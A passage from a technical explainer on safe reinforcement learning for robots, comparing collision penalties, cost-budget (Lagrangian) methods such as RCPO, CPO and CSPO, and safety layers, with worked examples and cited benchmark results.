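A higher discount factor does not always lower the threshold either. In another of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses a point per second until it reaches the far end, and gains a point per second while falling off the edge. In continuous time they weight a reward $t$ seconds away by $e^{-t/\tau}$. For a fall of one second and a shelf that takes five seconds to cross, their formula gives a threshold of 6.9 at $\tau = 0.5$, 4.4 at $\tau = 1$ and 5.4 at $\tau = 10$. The threshold first drops because a larger $\tau$ counts the penalty more fully, then rises because it also counts more of the points lost on the shelf.

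It helps to penalise the earliest event that makes failure certain. In the corridor, the designer could end the run and apply the penalty when the remaining distance falls below the stopping distance, rather than at the crash. Then $T = 0$, and for rewards between 0 and 1 the threshold is about 2 at either discount factor. But this requires a formula for the viability kernel, which is also the main requirement for a safety layer. An engineer who has that formula for training could also use it to check actions on the finished robot.

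### Shortcuts that usually work

The theorem does not cover chance. Suppose the robot can cut across a wet patch of floor, which is worth $\Delta$ points apart from the penalty and ends in a collision with probability $q$. The expected gain is $\Delta - qp$, so the best policy takes the shortcut unless

$$p > \frac{\Delta}{q}.$$

If the shortcut is worth one point and fails once in 10,000 attempts, the penalty must exceed 10,000 points to deter the robot. With a penalty of 100, the robot takes the shortcut every time. A fleet that passes the patch 1,000 times a day then has a collision about every ten days, even though training found the best policy for the reward it received.

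Many risks come in degrees, and no finite penalty may be enough to eliminate them. Suppose the floor is slightly unpredictable and the robot must choose how far from the wall it aims to stop. Each metre of margin loses it one point of progress, and the chance of touching the wall with a margin of $m$ metres is $e^{-m/0.1}$. With a collision penalty of $p$, the robot minimises $m + p\,e^{-m/0.1}$, and at the minimum the chance of a collision is $0.1/p$. A penalty of 100 gives one collision in 1,000 runs and a margin of 69 centimetres. A penalty of 1,000 gives one in 10,000 and a margin of 92 centimetres. The penalty works well here, since only 23 centimetres of extra margin makes collisions ten times rarer, but the risk never reaches zero.

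Massiani and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that their result extends to disturbances if the viability kernel is replaced by a smaller set of states from which the robot can stay safe under any disturbance. Where no such set exists, they suggest limiting the risk instead, and they expect penalties to make the controller worse at its task. If a requirement allows some failures, such as one broken delivery in 200, trading risk against reward is acceptable in principle, but the engineer cannot directly choose the resulting risk with a fixed penalty.

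### What a large penalty does to learning

A larger penalty would in principle fix every difficulty so far, but the robot must learn about it from samples. In the shortcut example with a penalty of 10,000, the average penalty per attempt is one point, but a single attempt incurs either 0 or 10,000, with a standard deviation of 100. The average over $n$ attempts has a standard error of $100/\sqrt{n}$. To estimate the average penalty to within about 0.1, the critic needs a million attempts at this one shortcut, as many records as a typical replay buffer holds. After 10,000 attempts there is still a 37% chance that the robot has had no collision, and until it has one, it sees only the shortcut's benefit.

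The collisions that do occur destabilize the critic's training. Even if the buffer held only attempts at the shortcut, only about one in 40 batches of 256 records would contain a collision. In that batch, a single record could have a squared error of around 100 million, compared with around one for an ordinary record. The critic's estimate therefore drifts upwards for many updates and then receives a very large correction. Reducing the penalty makes these corrections smaller but also makes the shortcut worth taking again.

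In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) deliberately tested an extreme case. They trained SAC agents for video games with penalty weights that rose as long as a requirement went unmet. For the first 7.5 million steps, they imposed an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground. The weight kept growing, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed. When they rescaled the penalty and reward weights to always sum to one, training remained stable. Because the weight kept growing, the experiment doesn't show where a fixed penalty becomes too large, but it does show that following the advice to choose the highest possible number can ruin a critic.

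The neural network causes a further problem, because the theorem assumes that lowering the value of a doomed state does not change the value of a safe one. In the corridor, a centimetre can separate a state worth at least 0 from one worth about −90. A network tends to smooth such a step, which may give some doomed states too high a value or some safe states too low a value. A larger penalty makes the step higher. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis breaks down for this reason when networks represent the value function, and they leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety.

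Large penalties also discourage exploration early in training, before the robot has learned to brake. If it earns ten points in a good run and crashes in half of its runs, a penalty of 1,000 makes the average run worth about −490, while standing still is worth 0. A policy that settles on standing still collects little data about moving, so the critic is unlikely to learn that moving carefully would be safe. SAC's entropy bonus counters this by keeping some movement in the policy, but it can also reward staying in a safe place. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) trained SAC on a simulated one-legged hopper with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states such as falling. At higher temperatures, the robot learned to hop forward in some training runs, and in others it stood still and collected the reward for staying upright.

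A robot can also learn to fail sooner to avoid further penalties. Suppose a robot loses one point per step for being close to the walls in a narrow stretch of corridor, takes 30 steps to cross it and earns five points at the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return for crossing is $-26.0 + 3.7 = -22.3$. If a crash loses 20 points and ends the run, crashing at once is the better choice. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a safety filter with a bonus for every step survived and a separate penalty for ending a run early, so that the learner could not escape future penalties by failing. These additions remove that incentive, but the designer then has two more weights to choose.

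### What the entropy bonus adds

SAC does not maximise reward alone, so the threshold in *Safe Value Functions* does not apply to it directly. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues later extended the analysis to SAC's objective, again assuming that actions have definite results, and also that the numbers of states and actions are finite. The best policy under this objective chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, which are never exactly zero, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. But a large enough penalty can push the probability of every unsafe action below any level the designer chooses.

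Consider a state with one safe and one unsafe action, a value gap of 10 between them and a temperature $\alpha$ of 1. The policy draws the unsafe action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{22{,}000}.$$

A robot that makes 20 decisions a second in states like this one draws an unsafe action about every 18 minutes. This rate depends on the ratio of the gap to the temperature. At a temperature of $\alpha = 2$, the robot draws an unsafe action about every seven seconds, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ about every nine months. A penalty that is large enough at one temperature can therefore be far too small at another. In the revised SAC, training sets the temperature, so the designer cannot calculate this ratio beforehand.

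The entropy bonus also helps protect the agent. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent can move in four directions and must not step off a cliff. Beside the cliff only three moves are safe, which limits a safe policy's entropy there to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, compared with $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ elsewhere. The agent loses part of its bonus by walking along the edge, so its most likely path moves further from the cliff as the temperature rises.

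The researchers found a similar effect in a simulated pendulum. It started upright and received more reward for leaning close to 40 degrees, an angle at which its motor was too weak to hold it up, and a penalty of 90 for tipping beyond 90 degrees. Policies trained at higher temperatures leaned less. They also withstood stronger disturbances when the researchers tested each policy's most likely action over 100 runs, with random disturbances added to the motor command. But higher temperatures also lowered the reward and, on the hopper, slowed the gait. For a fixed penalty, a higher temperature keeps the usual path further from danger but makes a random unsafe step more likely.

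The obvious remedy is to stop choosing actions at random after training. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues prove that if the penalty exceeds some finite value, the most likely action is safe in every state of the viability kernel. Engineers who deploy SAC with its mean action rely on a similar but not identical result. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, the actor's single normal distribution may cover both routes and have its mean in the middle, pointing at the obstacle.

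Using the mean also leaves the critic's errors in place. If the critic rates the unsafe action 10 points lower than it should, the policy is safer than necessary. If it rates the action more than 10 points too high in the example above, the mean action may be the unsafe one, and the robot will repeat the mistake every time it reaches that state. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) warns that a policy trained with a penalty may break its constraints, especially in situations unlike those in training. But it also shows that if a safe policy exists and the penalty is large enough, the optimal policy's actions are close to ones that strictly satisfy the constraints and still make progress. The paper uses this to justify adding a planner that enforces the constraints explicitly. If so, a penalty is worth having even if the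 robot later gets a safety layer, because the layer should then need to make only small corrections.

### Finding the weight by trial

Engineers seldom know the inputs to the threshold formula, so they usually try several weights and keep the one that works best. This can be easy when there is only one requirement. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compared five weights for a version of SAC on a small grid. A weight of 0.001 was almost the same as no penalty, but weights of 1, 5 and 10 all gave good results, so a designer could be off by a factor of ten within that range and still succeed.

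The right weight depends on the task, though. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) used a penalty to discourage a policy from proposing actions that a safeguard would have to correct. On a pendulum, every weight led to stable learning and fewer corrections. On a simulated quadrotor, only the higher weights did. A low weight worked best on a navigation task in which an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal. There, the penalty conflicted with the task because the most direct actions were usually unsafe.

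Roy and colleagues measured how the search for penalty weights grows with the number of requirements. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small arena. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each requirement's penalty weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent for three million steps with each combination of weights and tested it over 1,000 runs.

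| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

With the marker alone, all seven weights met the requirement, and the lower ones also left the agent good at its task. The lava requirement was much harder to combine with the task because lava lay in the way of the goal. The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 for the marker with 2 for lava, and 0.25 for the marker with 1 for lava. Most other agents either broke a requirement or did poorly at reaching the goal. The largest search used about a billion simulation steps, which would take a single real robot more than three years at ten steps a second.

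These numbers probably exaggerate the difficulty for some robots. The grid was coarse, and a good combination may have lain between its points. It also stopped at ten times the scale of the reward, well below some of the thresholds that Massiani and colleagues calculated. But the requirements were lenient for a robot among people, since an agent could spend one step in a hundred in lava and still pass. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes the same two kinds of failure in penalty methods generally: policies that are too cautious and policies that keep violating the limit. The paper proposes a competing method, but the sweep by Roy and colleagues supports its description.

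A different form of penalty makes the choice easier when the requirement is a limit on average cost. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, charge the policy only for the part of its expected cost $C(\pi)$ that exceeds the limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \kappa \max\{0,\; C(\pi) - d\}.$$

They apply this idea to each policy update and prove that the penalty is *exact*, meaning that a finite $\kappa$ gives the same best solutions as the constraint itself. For one limit, $\kappa$ must be at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the robot could gain reward if the limit were looser. If one more unit of cost would add five points of reward, a penalty of more than five points per unit removes any benefit from exceeding the limit. A penalty on the squared excess would not be exact. An excess of $\varepsilon$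 would then add $5\varepsilon$ in reward and subtract $\kappa\varepsilon^2$ in penalty, so for any finite $\kappa$ the robot would do best by exceeding the limit by $5/(2\kappa)$.

Even an exact penalty should not be as large as possible, because each update relies on data from the previous policy. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from using this data grows in proportion to $\kappa$ and to the square root of the distance between the old and new policies. A designer who doubles $\kappa$ must therefore cut that distance to a quarter to keep the same bound. The multiplier is unknown before training, but Zhang and colleagues report that one fixed $\kappa$ worked well across their tasks after they rescaled the reward and cost estimates to a common range. The penalty still limits only an average, so it cannot enforce a ban at every step. It does let the designer state the limit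 directly. In the sweep, Roy and colleagues knew from the start that the agent could spend 1% of its time in lava, but they had to search for a weight that would produce that figure.

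## Training against a cost budget

With the exact penalty of Zhang and colleagues, the designer can set a limit on average cost but must still choose the weight $\kappa$. Other methods find the weight during training, so the designer supplies only the cost budget, say half a second of motor overheating per run. The algorithm raises the weight on overheating while the robot exceeds the budget and lowers it while the robot stays under. As with a penalty, nothing in the finished controller checks individual actions, so these methods fall between a penalty and a safety layer.

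### Soft actor-critic with a price on cost

Ordinary SAC estimates future reward. The constrained version adds a critic $Q_c(s,a)$ that estimates the discounted cost following an action. It learns as the reward critics do, by moving towards a target:

$$y_c = c + \gamma\, Q_{\bar c}(s',a'),$$

with $a'$ and the bar as in the reward critics' target. This one has no entropy term, because the bonus for randomness belongs to the reward. Li and colleagues, who build their method on SAC, point out that the critic's dangerous error also changes direction. An actor that avoids cost finds actions whose cost the critic underestimates, so a cautious algorithm takes a high estimate of cost, just as it takes a low estimate of reward.

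The actor then lowers a combined loss:

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - \min_{i=1,2} Q_{r,i}(s,a) + \lambda\, Q_c(s,a)\right].$$

The *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda \ge 0$ is the number of reward points subtracted for each unit of cost. Suppose a burst of acceleration gains the corridor robot 0.3 points and adds a tenth of a second of overheating. With $\lambda = 2$, the burst is worth $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$ points and the actor learns to make it. With $\lambda = 5$, it is worth $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$ points and the actor learns to avoid it.

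The last update sets the price. If $\hat C$ is the measured average cost and $d$ the budget,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\},$$

with a small step size $\eta$. A robot that averages 0.8 seconds of overheating against a budget of 0.5 raises the price by 0.03 at each update when $\eta = 0.1$. If it averages 0.2 seconds, the price falls by the same amount. SAC now has two multipliers, since the temperature $\alpha$ already adjusts itself to hold entropy at its target.

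Here too, discounting can make the budget looser than intended. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ten units of cost spread evenly over 400 steps add up to only about 2.5 after discounting to the start of the run. An engineer who compares the critic's discounted estimate with an undiscounted limit of 10 per run therefore allows about four times the intended cost.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) avoids this mismatch. It trains a single critic on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$, with the usual discount, but updates $\lambda$ from the cost measured over whole runs. The constraint can then be on an average or a probability of failure as well as a discounted sum. A single critic is simpler than two, but its estimates go out of date whenever $\lambda$ changes, whereas with separate critics a new $\lambda$ affects the actor at once. Tessler and colleagues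 prove that RCPO reaches a policy within the limit if, among other conditions, every local minimum of the discounted penalty meets the limit. Their example is a robot with a limit on average torque, which it can always meet by applying no torque.

### A learned price and a hand-set one

In any single update, the actor is trained the same way whether its penalty weight is a learned multiplier or a fixed number. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a fixed penalty as the special case in which the multiplier's step size is zero. If the designer fixes the penalty weight and chooses it badly, the algorithm solves the wrong problem. With a learned multiplier, the designer chooses a step size instead, and a bad choice makes the algorithm solve the right problem slowly or unsteadily.

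Ramirez and colleagues compared penalty weights with a learned multiplier on a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the weights brought the average to within a percentage point of 70%, but 15 of the step sizes did. The learned multiplier reached the target with 84% accuracy, while the penalty weight that came closest to the target gave 74% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15.

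Tessler and colleagues made a similar comparison on six simulated robots, most of them with legs. To prolong the life of the motors, they limited average torque to 25%, and they trained each robot with PPO. Each cell below gives the average torque and then the reward:

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight 0.1 | Fixed weight 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
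| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

No fixed penalty weight suited every robot. A weight of 0.1 kept the half-cheetah well under the limit, but it barely moved, and the humanoid exceeded the limit at every fixed weight, including 100. RCPO came within two percentage points of the limit on five robots, but ended slightly above it on three of them. RCPO can also sacrifice reward needlessly. The walker met the limit with no penalty and earned more than five times as much reward as it did under RCPO.

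### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, puts the limit inside each update. Belouadah and colleagues describe it as an extension of PPO's predecessor, which limits how far one update may move the policy. From the current policy $\pi_k$, CPO looks for a nearby policy with the largest estimated gain in reward, subject to

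$$C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d.$$

Here $C(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's expected cost, and $A_c$ is the cost advantage, meaning how much more an action costs than the policy's average in that state. The left side is the new policy's predicted cost.

The prediction is inexact because the algorithm has data only from the old policy, which may visit different states from the new one. The algorithm also replaces the problem with a quadratic approximation that it can solve. Belouadah and colleagues report that the theoretical guarantees hold under idealised assumptions, and that the working algorithm needs a lot of computation and is sensitive to errors in the approximation. A robot trained with CPO can therefore exceed its budget after an update that was predicted to keep it within that budget.

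### A price at which every policy scores the same

Even a perfectly chosen price may not produce a policy that meets the budget, as Massiani and colleagues show with a problem that has only two actions. An agent starts in a safe state. The first action keeps it there and earns nothing, and the second earns a point and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. If the agent takes the risky action with probability $\theta$, the problem is

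$$\max_{0 \le \theta \le 1} \; 0.1\,\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.1\,\theta \le 0.01.$$

The best policy takes the risky action with probability $\theta = 0.1$, which uses up the whole risk allowance.

Now remove the limit and charge a penalty $p$ for failure. In the example, the penalty carries one more discount factor than the reward, so the agent maximises

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p).$$

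With a penalty of 9.9 the bracket is positive and the agent does best by always taking the risky action, at ten times the permitted risk. With a penalty of 10.1 the bracket is negative and the agent never takes it. At exactly 10 the bracket is zero, and every probability from 0 to 1 scores the same. (If the penalty carried the same discount as the risk, the critical value would be 1, with the same tie.)

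*Strong duality* guarantees that the right policy is among the best ones at the critical penalty weight, but it does not rule out ties with other policies. A learning algorithm that finds this weight and then maximises the penalised reward may return the right policy, one that underuses the allowance, or one that always fails. Massiani and colleagues explain that the tie is unavoidable because an ordinary reward maximiser mixes two actions only when they have equal value, so a weight that permits mixing must make the safe and risky actions equally good.

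SAC's entropy bonus breaks the tie. If the agent makes the choice once and receives a bonus $\alpha\mathcal{H}$ for randomness, its best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = \exp\left(\frac{0.1\,(1 - 0.1\,p)}{\alpha}\right).$$

For $\alpha = 0.02$, a penalty of about 14.4 makes $\theta = 0.1$ the only optimal probability, so the multiplier can settle at that value. The old critical penalty of 10 would now give $\theta = 0.5$, five times the permitted risk, so the correct penalty depends on the temperature $\alpha$ as well as on the task.

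The tie matters again when the engineer removes the randomness after training. In this example, a robot that always takes the most likely action never takes the risk, so it is safe but gives up the reward. If the budget had instead permitted taking the risk with probability 0.6, the most likely action would be the risky one. The deterministic robot would then exceed its budget by two thirds, although the random policy met it exactly. An engineer who plans to deploy a deterministic version of the policy should therefore measure its cost separately.

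According to Csaba Szepesvári's post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a problem with finitely many states and actions and $n$ limits has a best policy that randomises in at most $n$ states. With a single budget, it randomises in at most one state. But the post also shows that the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best random one, and that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

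### Why the cost oscillates

The multiplier reacts to cost that the robot has already incurred. Suppose the right multiplier is 5 points per second of overheating and training starts it at zero. At 0.03 per update, it takes about 167 updates to reach 5, and the robot exceeds its budget throughout. The multiplier keeps rising until the average cost falls below the limit. By then it may be too high, which makes the robot overcautious until it comes back down. Belouadah and colleagues describe this lag as a known weakness of Lagrangian methods.

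A larger step size shortens the wait but makes overshooting more likely. Another remedy is an extra charge that depends on the present violation. In CSPO, the method that Belouadah and colleagues propose, the price that acts on the policy is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \beta\,\frac{\max\{0,\; C - d\}}{\lVert \nabla C \rVert^2},$$

where $\nabla C$ is the gradient of the cost with respect to the network's weights and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. The second term appears as soon as the robot exceeds the budget and vanishes when it returns. Dividing by the squared gradient weakens the correction where a small change in the weights would change the cost a lot. Ramirez and colleagues recommend a related device from control engineering, a proportional-integral controller, which also responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated one.

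Szepesvári blames a different cause, how fast algorithms adjust the multiplier relative to the policy. In his simulation, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which loses a point, and it must choose the losing action at least half the time. The best policy picks each action with probability one half. When the multiplier changed more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between always and never choosing the losing action. One extreme was best when the multiplier was slightly below a critical value and the other was best when it was slightly above, and the policy had time to reach each extreme. When the multiplier changed faster than the policy, the probability settled at one half, slowly and with visible oscillation.

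RCPO updates the multiplier most slowly, which is the order that failed in this simulation. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges under their assumptions, but the simulation is a good reason to doubt that the proof is enough in practice for problems whose best policy has to randomise. However, Szepesvári says he has not seen a complete analysis of the opposite order either, and his example depends on a jump between extremes that SAC's entropy bonus softens.

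### Budgets close to zero

When the budget is small, the collision rate measured from each batch of runs is an unreliable basis for updating the multiplier. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per run and a policy meets it exactly, a batch of 100 runs contains no collision 37% of the time, one collision 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. The multiplier falls, stays the same or rises accordingly, although the policy is the same in each case. Measuring the collision rate to within about a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 runs, or 28 hours of driving at ten seconds per run, and the policy changes again at the next update.

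With a budget of zero, the multiplier can never fall, because the measured cost is never negative. Belouadah and colleagues' analysis assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero. If actions have deterministic results, the multiplier may still stop at a useful level. *Safe Value Functions* proves that some finite penalty is enough, so collisions end once the multiplier exceeds that penalty and the learner has found the best policy. However, SAC's stochastic policy gives every action a positive density, so it will keep colliding occasionally. Each collision raises the multiplier until it reaches a cap or the critic becomes unstable, as happened when Roy and colleagues set an impossible requirement.

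Designers can avoid the shortage of data by setting a budget for a more common event, such as coming within 20 centimetres of the wall, which gives the multiplier a steady signal. The budget then limits near misses, though, so designers have to find out separately how many of them end in contact.

### Can a constraint become part of the reward?

People disagree about whether constrained training is necessary partly because they disagree about the *reward hypothesis*. This hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If it is true, a cost budget is only an inconvenient way to express a reward that the designer has not yet found.

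Szepesvári argues that the hypothesis is too narrow for problems with limits on expected totals. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may need a random policy, so in general no single reward over the same states and actions can replace the constraint. He calls using the ideal multiplier as a fixed weight the "scalarization fallacy", which the tie in the two-action example illustrates. A gradient method designed for one reward can still solve the constrained problem if another loop keeps readjusting the weights, so he does not dismiss work on single rewards.

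This objection does not apply when the permitted risk is zero. Massiani and colleagues show that the constrained problem is then an ordinary MDP whose states are those in the viability kernel and whose actions are those that stay inside it. A deterministic policy is good enough in this case, and a large penalty can reproduce the constraint. So when actions have deterministic results, a reward can express a requirement never to fail, but a limit of one failure in a hundred runs may need a separate constraint. This reverses the common view that penalties suit lenient requirements and constraints suit strict ones.

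Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed weights are the wrong default for any requirement that is not negotiable. One of their reasons is that in some problems no weight works. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, with the condition that $\sin x$ is at most 0.5. The answer is $x = \pi/6$. With a fixed weight $w$, the learner minimises $\cos x + w \sin x$, a curve that bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one end. Every weight below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the condition, and every weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which is needlessly strict. No weight makes $\pi/6$ even tie for the best score, whereas the right policy in the two-action example does tie at the critical weight.

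It is unclear how often robots meet this second difficulty. When a policy may randomise freely, any two policies can be mixed, which removes dents in the trade-off curve between reward and cost. A network that outputs one normal distribution per state cannot represent every mixture, so the dents may return. The plain Lagrangian method also fails on the example. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer only after damping the multiplier's updates.

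Their other two reasons are the number of training runs needed to find a weight and the loss of accountability. In one example, searching for a network with half of its connections removed took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method needs one. They also argue that others can check a stated limit, whereas an engineer can relax the requirement by lowering a penalty weight, which looks like routine tuning. This is a strong argument for anyone who must judge another team's robot. It also applies to evaluation, since a team that trained with a penalty can still publish a limit and test against it.

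They consider five objections to their own position:

- Some quantities are preferences without a natural threshold. They agree, and recommend penalties for these.
- Fixed penalties fit existing software. They reply that a Lagrangian method fits it nearly as well, and they measured an increase in training time of about 5% in one experiment and under 2% in another.
- Penalties often give acceptable results. They answer that an acceptable compromise is not the same as meeting a requirement.
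- Constrained training can oscillate or diverge. They accept this but see it as a reason to improve the methods.
- A limit that holds on the training data may fail on new data. They reply that penalties generalise no better.

The last reply soundly defends constraints against penalties, but both methods still have the same weakness for a robot among people. The criticism of penalties also covers only fixed weights on the whole cost, so it doesn't cover the exact penalty of Zhang and colleagues, which applies only to cost above the budget.

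### How well trained robots keep to their budgets

Constrained algorithms do not always outperform penalty methods on benchmarks. Massiani and colleagues cite a comparison on Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards, in which penalty methods found useful policies within the limit and outperformed CPO. This does not establish that hand-set weights work better than CPO, because researchers sometimes also use "penalty" for learned multipliers. Belouadah and colleagues credit a 2019 study by Ray and colleagues with introducing PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a learned multiplier. They also cite the study as evidence that simple gradient methods can match or beat the more elaborate class of methods that includes CPO.

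Their own 2026 comparison uses nine tasks from the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost budget of 25 per run. In five tasks, a legged or swimming robot must move forward without going too fast. In the other four, a simple robot must reach targets among hazards. The table gives the return for seven of the tasks, with the cost in brackets. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the results from the last 100 training rounds over five repetitions.

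| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,213 (18.3) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,639 (28.1) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Car, buttons | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.85 (33.3) | 0.70 (23.4) |
| Car, goal | 27.7 (26.8) | 26.7 (27.4) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| Point, buttons | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.0 (25.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| Point, goal | 21.8 (22.0) | 22.6 (26.9) | 23.8 (23.7) |

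CPO exceeded the budget on four of these tasks, once by a third. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on three, by less than 2 units each time, although on the hopper it earned little more than a third of CPO's return. CSPO stayed within the budget on all nine tasks, but on the half-cheetah at least four other methods earned more within the budget. Belouadah and colleagues set CSPO's correction strength separately for the two families of tasks, which reintroduces some of the tuning that constrained training is meant to avoid.

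These results are from the end of training, and the robots broke their limits before then. After a violation on the ant, humanoid and half-cheetah, CSPO took about two to seven rounds of training on average to bring the cost back under the limit. This is harmless in simulation, but a real robot would spend those rounds moving too fast, or colliding with things if the cost counts collisions.

### The average depends on where the robot trained

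A robot that meets its budget in training may exceed it when the mixture of floors, loads and starting positions changes. Suppose 1% of training runs take place on a wet floor, and the robot collides once in each of them and never on a dry floor. It averages 0.01 collisions per run, which meets a budget of 0.01. In a month when 20% of the runs are on a wet floor, the same policy averages 0.2 collisions per run, twenty times the budget. The budget didn't require training to prevent the wet-floor collisions, because it limited only the average over all runs.

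In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be best from every starting state, regardless of the mixture of starting states. Szepesvári shows with a two-state example that this can fail when expected cost is limited, and the best policy then depends on the share of runs that begin in each state. A more thorough search for the best policy would therefore not help the robot on the wet floor. The engineer can train on more wet-floor runs or give those runs a separate cost budget, but must anticipate wet floors to do either.

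The post also mentions a classical alternative, the safety filter, which works on single actions. The filter and the robot together form a new environment for the learner, which only has to maximise reward, while safety depends on how the filter is designed.

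## Checking and correcting each action with a safety layer

A safety layer checks every action before it reaches the motors, so its protection does not depend on how well the task policy has learned or how many training runs were on a wet floor. A SAC policy picks accelerations almost at random before its first update, but a correct layer still keeps the robot from hitting the wall. Penalties and budgets cannot do this, because the policy learns from them only after it has taken actions they count as unsafe. The layer's guarantee has a short proof, which depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

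### Why no policy can leave the set

Suppose the engineer has found a set of states $\mathcal{K}$ that contains no failure states, and that in each of its states at least one action keeps the robot in $\mathcal{K}$ whatever disturbance occurs. The viability kernel is the largest such set, but a smaller one will do. The layer lets through any action that is certain to keep the robot in $\mathcal{K}$ and replaces every other action with one that does. The proof then takes three steps:

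1. The robot starts in $\mathcal{K}$.
2. Whenever the robot is in $\mathcal{K}$, at least one action keeps it there. The layer sends such an action to the motors, so the next state is also in $\mathcal{K}$.
3. Repeating step 2 shows that the robot is in $\mathcal{K}$ at every later step. Since $\mathcal{K}$ contains no failure states, the robot never fails.

The proof does not involve the task policy, so it holds even if the policy is untrained, badly trained or designed to crash the robot. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, prove a general version that holds for every task policy. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same induction for methods that guarantee safety both during and after training.

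The proof makes these assumptions:

- The model predicts every next state that the real robot could reach. It may be much simpler than the robot, as long as it errs on the cautious side.
- The sensors give the true state, or a range of states that contains it.
- Disturbances such as wheel slip stay within a known bound.
- The layer can find a safe action in time, and the motors can carry it out.
- The robot starts in $\mathcal{K}$ and does not fail between two checks.

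The corridor robot needs 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s on the wet floor, which halves its braking. A safety layer designed for a dry floor would still allow that speed 1.2 metres from the wall, and the robot would hit it. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot be used without a sufficiently cautious model. Hsu and colleagues likewise treat a guarantee as a statement of the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not happen, rather than a promise of "absolute safety".

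One easily found safe set consists of the states in which the robot stands still, clear of the wall, but a layer built on it would never let the robot move. A *perfect safety layer* uses the whole viability kernel and changes only actions that would take the robot out of it. Hsu and colleagues show that the best task policy behind a perfect layer earns as much reward as the best safe controller. They add that engineers cannot compute such a layer for most robots of practical interest, so real designs use a smaller set or an approximation.

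### The corridor robot at 1.2 metres

The corridor robot is simple enough for an exact check. It is 1.2 metres from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and it can stop if the remaining distance is at least $v^2/4$. The task policy proposes an acceleration of +2 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. The layer calculates where the robot would then be and how far it would need to stop:

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
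|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.99 m | 2.2 m/s | 1.21 m |
| 0 | 1.00 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m |
| −2 | 1.01 m | 1.8 m/s | 0.81 m |

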